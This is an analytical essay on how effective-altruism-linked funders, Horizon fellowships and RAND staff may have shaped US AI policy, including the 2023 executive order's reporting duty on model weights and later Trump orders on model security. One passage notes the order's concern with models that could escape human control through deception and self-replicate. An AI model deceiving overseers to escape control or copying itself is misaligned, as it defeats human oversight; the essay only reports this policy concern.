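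Zwetsloot said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not steer fellows to particular offices. He told the Chronicle that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decides his own policy and that senior aides always supervise the fellow. Blumenthal's office also said he makes his own decisions.

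Senate offices take fellows because they lack the expertise themselves, which limits how well anyone there can check a fellow's advice, even though senators make the decisions. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is…* (Irwin, 2026) found that members of the House still appeared to employ nobody who worked only on AI. Zwetsloot agreed that permanent staff would be better and said he hoped programmes like his would become unnecessary.

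He and Levine also pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) did the same thing. That defence soon looked weaker. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had provided about 35% of the money for six new AAAS fellows working on AI in the Senate. Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, each took one of the AAAS fellows. Horizon had given AAAS $150,000 to help start the scheme.

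The companies had a much more direct interest in AI law than Open Philanthropy did, and Stretton objected to that programme too. TechCongress, by contrast, had started with funding from the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman but no longer took corporate money, and it was wary of applicants who wanted to work only on AI. Its example suggests a fellowship can supply expertise without some of the features that critics disliked in Horizon.

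### Cruz's letters and the Buchanan documents

In July 2024, Senator Cruz wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce and Transportation departments and the National Science Foundation about their use of borrowed staff. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), he asked for information about anyone they had brought in under the IPA to carry out the 2023 executive order. His letter to the science foundation, on the Senate Commerce Committee website, cites Bordelon's October article.

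The order seemed to require hundreds of new staff, but the White House announced in April 2024 that agencies had completed all the required actions after hiring only 150 people into AI roles. Cruz inferred that they must have relied on "temporary—but influential" outsiders. They may have, but existing employees and contractors could also have done the work. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials*, raised the possibility that agencies were borrowing "Big Tech AI employees". The IPA doesn't let a company lend its staff directly, so any such influence would have had to come through a nonprofit or a university.

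In April 2026, the Washington Examiner used documents from a freedom-of-information request to show that Matheny had arranged one such loan while at the White House in 2021 and 2022. He used the IPA to hire Ben Buchanan, who directed a project on cybersecurity and AI at CSET. Buchanan then helped write the administration's AI policy, including its limits on exports of advanced chips to China. The Examiner emphasised that CSET depended on Open Philanthropy and that Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic, which later supported the export limits.

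The documents are good evidence that Matheny recruited from the think tank he had founded, which is common in Washington and fair to report, but they do little to show that a donor bought influence. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so his case is quite different from a Horizon fellowship. Anthropic's letter to the Trump administration supporting the limits also came several years after Matheny hired Buchanan. The Examiner itself acknowledged that such ties do not mean donors dictated anyone's opinions.

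Buchanan replied that he had taken leave from his professorship, had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules", and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

### Horizon since 2023

Tax filings now provide part of the answer that Zwetsloot did not give. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. The largest, $11.8 million in 2023, came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures. It was 39% of the total and more than four times the $2.66 million that Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

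Another 59% came through donor-advised funds, charities that pass on gifts at the suggestion of donors whose names are not in the filings. Some of that money may also be Moskovitz's. Horizon told the Examiner that its many donors "span the ideological spectrum", but the filings don't show whether this is true. The Maurice Amado Foundation, one of two other supporters that the Chronicle named in 2023, gave $25,000. Horizon takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs.

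The programme has grown a great deal. The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in an early 2026 job advert that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and planned to place another 35 that year. In late 2025, the Examiner counted nine who had gone to Republican offices in Congress and six who had gone to Democratic ones. Horizon's profiles describe one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee "supporting export controls" and another who studied them at the Commerce Department. Many effective altruists favour these controls, as do many national security hawks, and some fellows have published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments.

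The Trump administration now uses "effective altruism" as a term of abuse. In September 2026, the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Horizon still has ties in Washington, however. It runs a workshop on AI and security with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank. People who attended the previous year's workshop now have posts or affiliations at the White House science office, CAISI and the Heritage Foundation, according to a notice from Harvard (2026).

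In mid-2026 Horizon also launched a fellowship to move people quickly into federal offices that work on AI security, the subject Goldman had started from. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* told applicants that some agencies with important new duties had at most a handful of full-time staff on AI, so one more expert could make a real difference to an office. If one expert can have that much influence, it is also worth asking who pays them.

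## How far the network shaped policy

The grants, friendships and fellowships matter most if they changed what the government did. In late 2023 critics said they had. They argued that RAND staff with EA ties had shaped the 2023 executive order, and that talk of human extinction was drawing Washington's attention away from harms AI was already doing. There is fairly good evidence that RAND staff helped write the order, but not that they are why it covered model weights. There is less evidence on whether talk of extinction diverted attention, and it is more mixed.

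### What the order required, and when the idea appeared

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. Developers had to report "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect" the weights of such models, but they did not have to meet any security standard, so a company with weak defences could have complied by describing them accurately.

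Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

In July 2023, the White House had already obtained a promise from seven AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to invest in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights", according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They also agreed to treat the weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs required it and set up a programme to detect insider threats, as JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* explains. Eight more companies signed on 12 September, and officials said in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration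 Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that they were already developing an executive order.

By then, senior officials were also worried about theft. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* cites warnings from Paul Nakasone, who headed the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, that China or other adversaries might try to steal leading companies' models. Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser, said the government had already briefed the leading laboratories on cybersecurity. Goldman did not list any of the three among the people with EA ties.

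Nevo told Goldman that the White House had secured the July commitments months before RAND's interim report on weights, so the report can't have inspired them. It probably didn't inspire the clause on weights in Biden's 30 October order either. Goldman was still calling the report new in mid-December, and it may have appeared after Biden signed the order. The network could still have influenced policy in other ways. Nevo and his co-authors could have given officials the same advice earlier and in person, and Anthropic, which had EA ties of its own, was one of the companies that made the July commitments.

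### RAND's part in the drafting

Bordelon's evidence for RAND's role came from an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that RAND consulted extensively on the order and helped draft the final documents. According to Senator Cruz's later, more detailed summary of Politico's findings, Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for section 4, which contains the duty to report on weights. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, apparently at the recorded meeting.

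According to Cruz's paraphrase, a RAND spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. The AI researcher objected to this role. In remarks quoted by Liberty Nation, the researcher argued that when a think tank is the first to recommend key provisions, instead of helping an administration write up its own priorities, it has gone from a "technical assistance operation" to an "influence operation".

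The distinction is useful but hard to apply here. Matheny and Alstott had worked together in the White House until 2022, so it would have been natural for former colleagues to ask them for ideas. An outsider could hardly tell who thought of a clause first. Bordelon told Schreckinger that the move from the White House to RAND was not necessarily unusual. He was more bothered by the two men's links to an ideological movement that he associated with the top AI companies.

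Nevo's denial was narrower than it may have looked in Goldman's column. He told VentureBeat that he and the Meselson Center had not been directly involved in the executive order or even aware of it, and that their work had not affected its security rules. But he said their work might have indirectly influenced other parts. He may have been thinking of the centre's work on synthetic DNA, since Biden told agencies to develop a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA.

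There is no particular reason to doubt Nevo, but he spoke only for himself and a small centre. Politico had named Alstott, his co-author on the weights report, who directed a different RAND centre. Nevo could have known nothing about the order while Alstott was drafting parts of it.

RAND also received ideas from outside. In the final version of the weights report, Nevo and colleagues thanked Neuberger, Anthropic's Jason Clinton and others for contributing to its ideas, which makes it even harder to tell where a proposal started.

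### Cruz's letter and RAND's later account

On 13 September 2024, Cruz wrote to Matheny for the Senate Commerce Committee and demanded a detailed explanation of RAND's role. He argued that the order contained all six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. The overlap suggests influence, but the White House had announced a week before the testimony that it was working on an order. Alstott may have recommended measures that officials already favoured, or that many others wanted.

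The letter adds little independent evidence because Cruz relied on Politico for most of what he wrote about the drafting. It also contains mistakes. Cruz still listed Matheny as an Anthropic trustee, citing a September 2023 company announcement, although Matheny's term was due to end that December. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies. He tied RAND's work to the much broader accusation that the Biden administration wanted to use AI rules to censor Americans.

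Senator Cruz's questions were better than his argument. He also asked for a list of meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). Together with dated drafts, that list could show whether RAND proposed a clause or only edited it.

In September 2025, a RAND spokesperson said in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers had supplied expertise and analysis "in response to requests from policymakers". The statement is consistent with Politico's claim about Alstott. It is harder to reconcile with Matheny's reported remarks before the signing, unless he was describing his staff's work. It also emphasizes officials' requests rather than RAND's initial recommendations, though both accounts can be true if officials asked RAND what it would recommend.

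Fox News also found a 2017 talk Matheny gave to an effective altruism forum while he worked at IARPA. He said there was "low-hanging fruit within government positions" for effective altruists to pick, and that even "fairly junior positions" could "wield incredible influence". An unnamed former defence official called this a plan to infiltrate government. RAND's spokesperson said Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service. The talk is good evidence that he wanted people in the movement to have influence, but it isn't evidence of what anyone did with that influence six years later.

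RAND staff probably wrote or substantially shaped parts of section 4. It is less likely that they put model weights on the agenda, since the companies had already made their promise and the head of the NSA was already worried about theft. If EA ideas influenced the text, they more likely influenced other passages, though any link between those passages and RAND is a guess. Biden's definition of a dangerous model included one that could escape human control through deception, and companies had to report tests of whether their models could replicate themselves.

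### Whether extinction crowded out other harms

Bremmer put the complaint about attention most simply, telling Goldman that once people discuss the end of the world as a realistic possibility, "logically every other kind of ...". This is roughly true of someone who ranks problems by expected harm alone. But members of Congress also answer to voters and committee chairs and react to the news, so it isn't obvious that they would reason this way.

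Goldman's other interviewees mostly gave their opinions of effective altruism rather than saying whether it had distracted anyone. Frosst was the most hostile. He did not think language models posed an existential threat, and he objected to the movement's habit of putting a number on the good a person does. He thought this led people to conclude that they should make as much money as possible and spend it all on existential risk from AI. Shoham saw "thoughtful attention" to responsible use alongside "less grounded fear-mongering". DeBeaubien worried about how employees were using chatbots and hardly thought about AI taking over.

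Posard came closer to Bremmer's point. He found neither EA nor accelerationism "particularly helpful" when there were "very real problems today". But Beall thought the risks of AI were clear and wanted sensible safeguards, and said it was wrong to think officials were "being duped". None of the six named a law or programme that Washington had neglected because of concern about existential risk.

Bordelon gave a more concrete account in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, which Politico published in late December 2023. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers, had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which received extensive funding from Open Philanthropy. She said her superiors repeatedly pressed researchers to concentrate on "global catastrophic biological risks", even if that meant ignoring other topics, explicitly to secure future grants. The centre replied that its work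 on large-scale biological threats "long predated" its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016, and that it did not work on existential threats.

Connell's account is more about biosecurity than AI, and her former employer disputed the implication. But she described, on the record, a funder's priorities pushing out other research. Most of the researchers who made similar complaints to Bordelon spoke anonymously, some because EA-linked groups funded their employers.

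The evidence of influence in Congress was mixed. Representative Ted Lieu told Bordelon that far fewer people asked him for rules on biased facial recognition than raised existential threats. That suggests lopsided lobbying, although Lieu was clearly still aware of the facial recognition issue. Representative Valerie Foushee called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". Senator Cory Booker said he was concerned about them but stressed the AI that employers and advertisers were already using.

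Other lawmakers sounded much closer to the movement. Senators Mitt Romney and Maggie Hassan spoke at length about the dangers of AI at a September hearing with witnesses from RAND and CSET, probably the one at which Alstott testified. Senator Rounds, whose office had fellows funded by outside donors, said that the thought of a biological war kept him up at night. But he also said he was unwilling to significantly slow American companies while Chinese ones raced ahead. One of the anonymous researchers, who was unsympathetic to the movement, told Bordelon that scary hyperbole works on a policymaker for about two meetings, after which its effect fades unless someone suggests what to do.

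The executive order is evidence against the strong version of the claim, that advisers worried about extinction captured the drafting. Bordelon presented RAND's part in the order as one of the movement's significant wins, but Biden's eight guiding principles in it left a lot of room for other concerns, including support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy.

Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Bordelon it was a mistake to treat the group's focus on catastrophe as "a dismissal of all other research". He said critics had derided its pandemic work as speculative before COVID, and that data on catastrophes that haven't happened will always be limited. He acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement" about AI. This is a reasonable defence of studying unlikely disasters but a weaker answer to Connell and Lieu, who were complaining about the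 effect on other subjects when one has most of the money.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how warnings of AI catastrophe affect public concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, showing people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

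This counts against the idea that fear of extinction drives out other fears. But a survey respondent can worry about two things without neglecting either, whereas a committee can hold only so many hearings and a think tank has only so many researchers. Reading a few headlines is also very different from working for a year beside a fellow who specialises in one kind of risk.

### Guarding models without effective altruism

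Goldman's interviewees disagreed more about effective altruism than about protecting model weights. Only three discussed weights in her article, and none wanted to leave them unguarded. Frosst said Cohere protected its weights because losing them would hurt the business. Shoham said AI21 kept its weights secret to protect trade secrets, though he doubted that weights were "the key enabler of bad actors". Bremmer saw a "legitimate debate" about open and closed models, and thought it wrong to attribute the push for security purely to cynical business motives.

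Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had reportedly criticised effective altruism's "self righteousness" in a letter to staff, but Cohere was one of the eight companies that signed the White House commitments in September 2023, including the one on model weights.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the reporting duty. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 his advisers were close to adopting many Biden-era AI policies. The immediate cause was Mythos, a model Anthropic announced that April, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, even suggested a licensing scheme like the one for new medicines. Technology executives objected to the plans, and the White House called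 off a signing ceremony on 21 May.

On 2 June, Trump signed a softer order, the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which made it US policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". Developers could choose to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them; CSIS notes that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump expressly ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

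A few days later, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) for the military and intelligence agencies. Trump gave officials 120 days to set up partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced American AI. The government might share intelligence on threats, help vet staff, stage joint mock attacks and strengthen data centre defences. The aim, according to Government Executive (2026), was to keep advanced models from being stolen, copied or compromised.

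Neither document mentions weights by name, though both are broad enough to cover their theft. In the memorandum, Trump singled out the threat of distillation, in which someone repeatedly queries a model and uses the answers to build another that mimics it. Securing the weights doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never needs them. The White House had accused China of distillation on an "industrial" scale in April.

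RAND's researchers have also looked beyond the security of model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues including Nevo, covers the know-how behind better models. This know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation.

The administration has therefore continued to support protecting frontier models, even though it uses "effective altruism" as an insult and has fought openly with Anthropic. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" in February 2026, which a federal judge later found unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center. The Commerce Department then restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and Horizon describes the department's use of export controls that June to keep a frontier model from foreign users.

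Rivalry with China and the value of trade secrets are reason enough to guard a model, as they were for Nakasone and Frosst in 2023. Concern about model security therefore probably didn't depend on EA, but this doesn't show who pressed it hardest in Biden's White House. RAND remains involved in AI policy and told Fox News that much of its work, including studies of secure data centres, now bears on Trump's AI Action Plan.

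Biden had turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty to report, but Trump ended that duty and went back to inviting companies to cooperate. If RAND's advisers influenced the 2023 rules on weights, they more likely did so by helping to create the duty than by recognizing that the weights were worth stealing.
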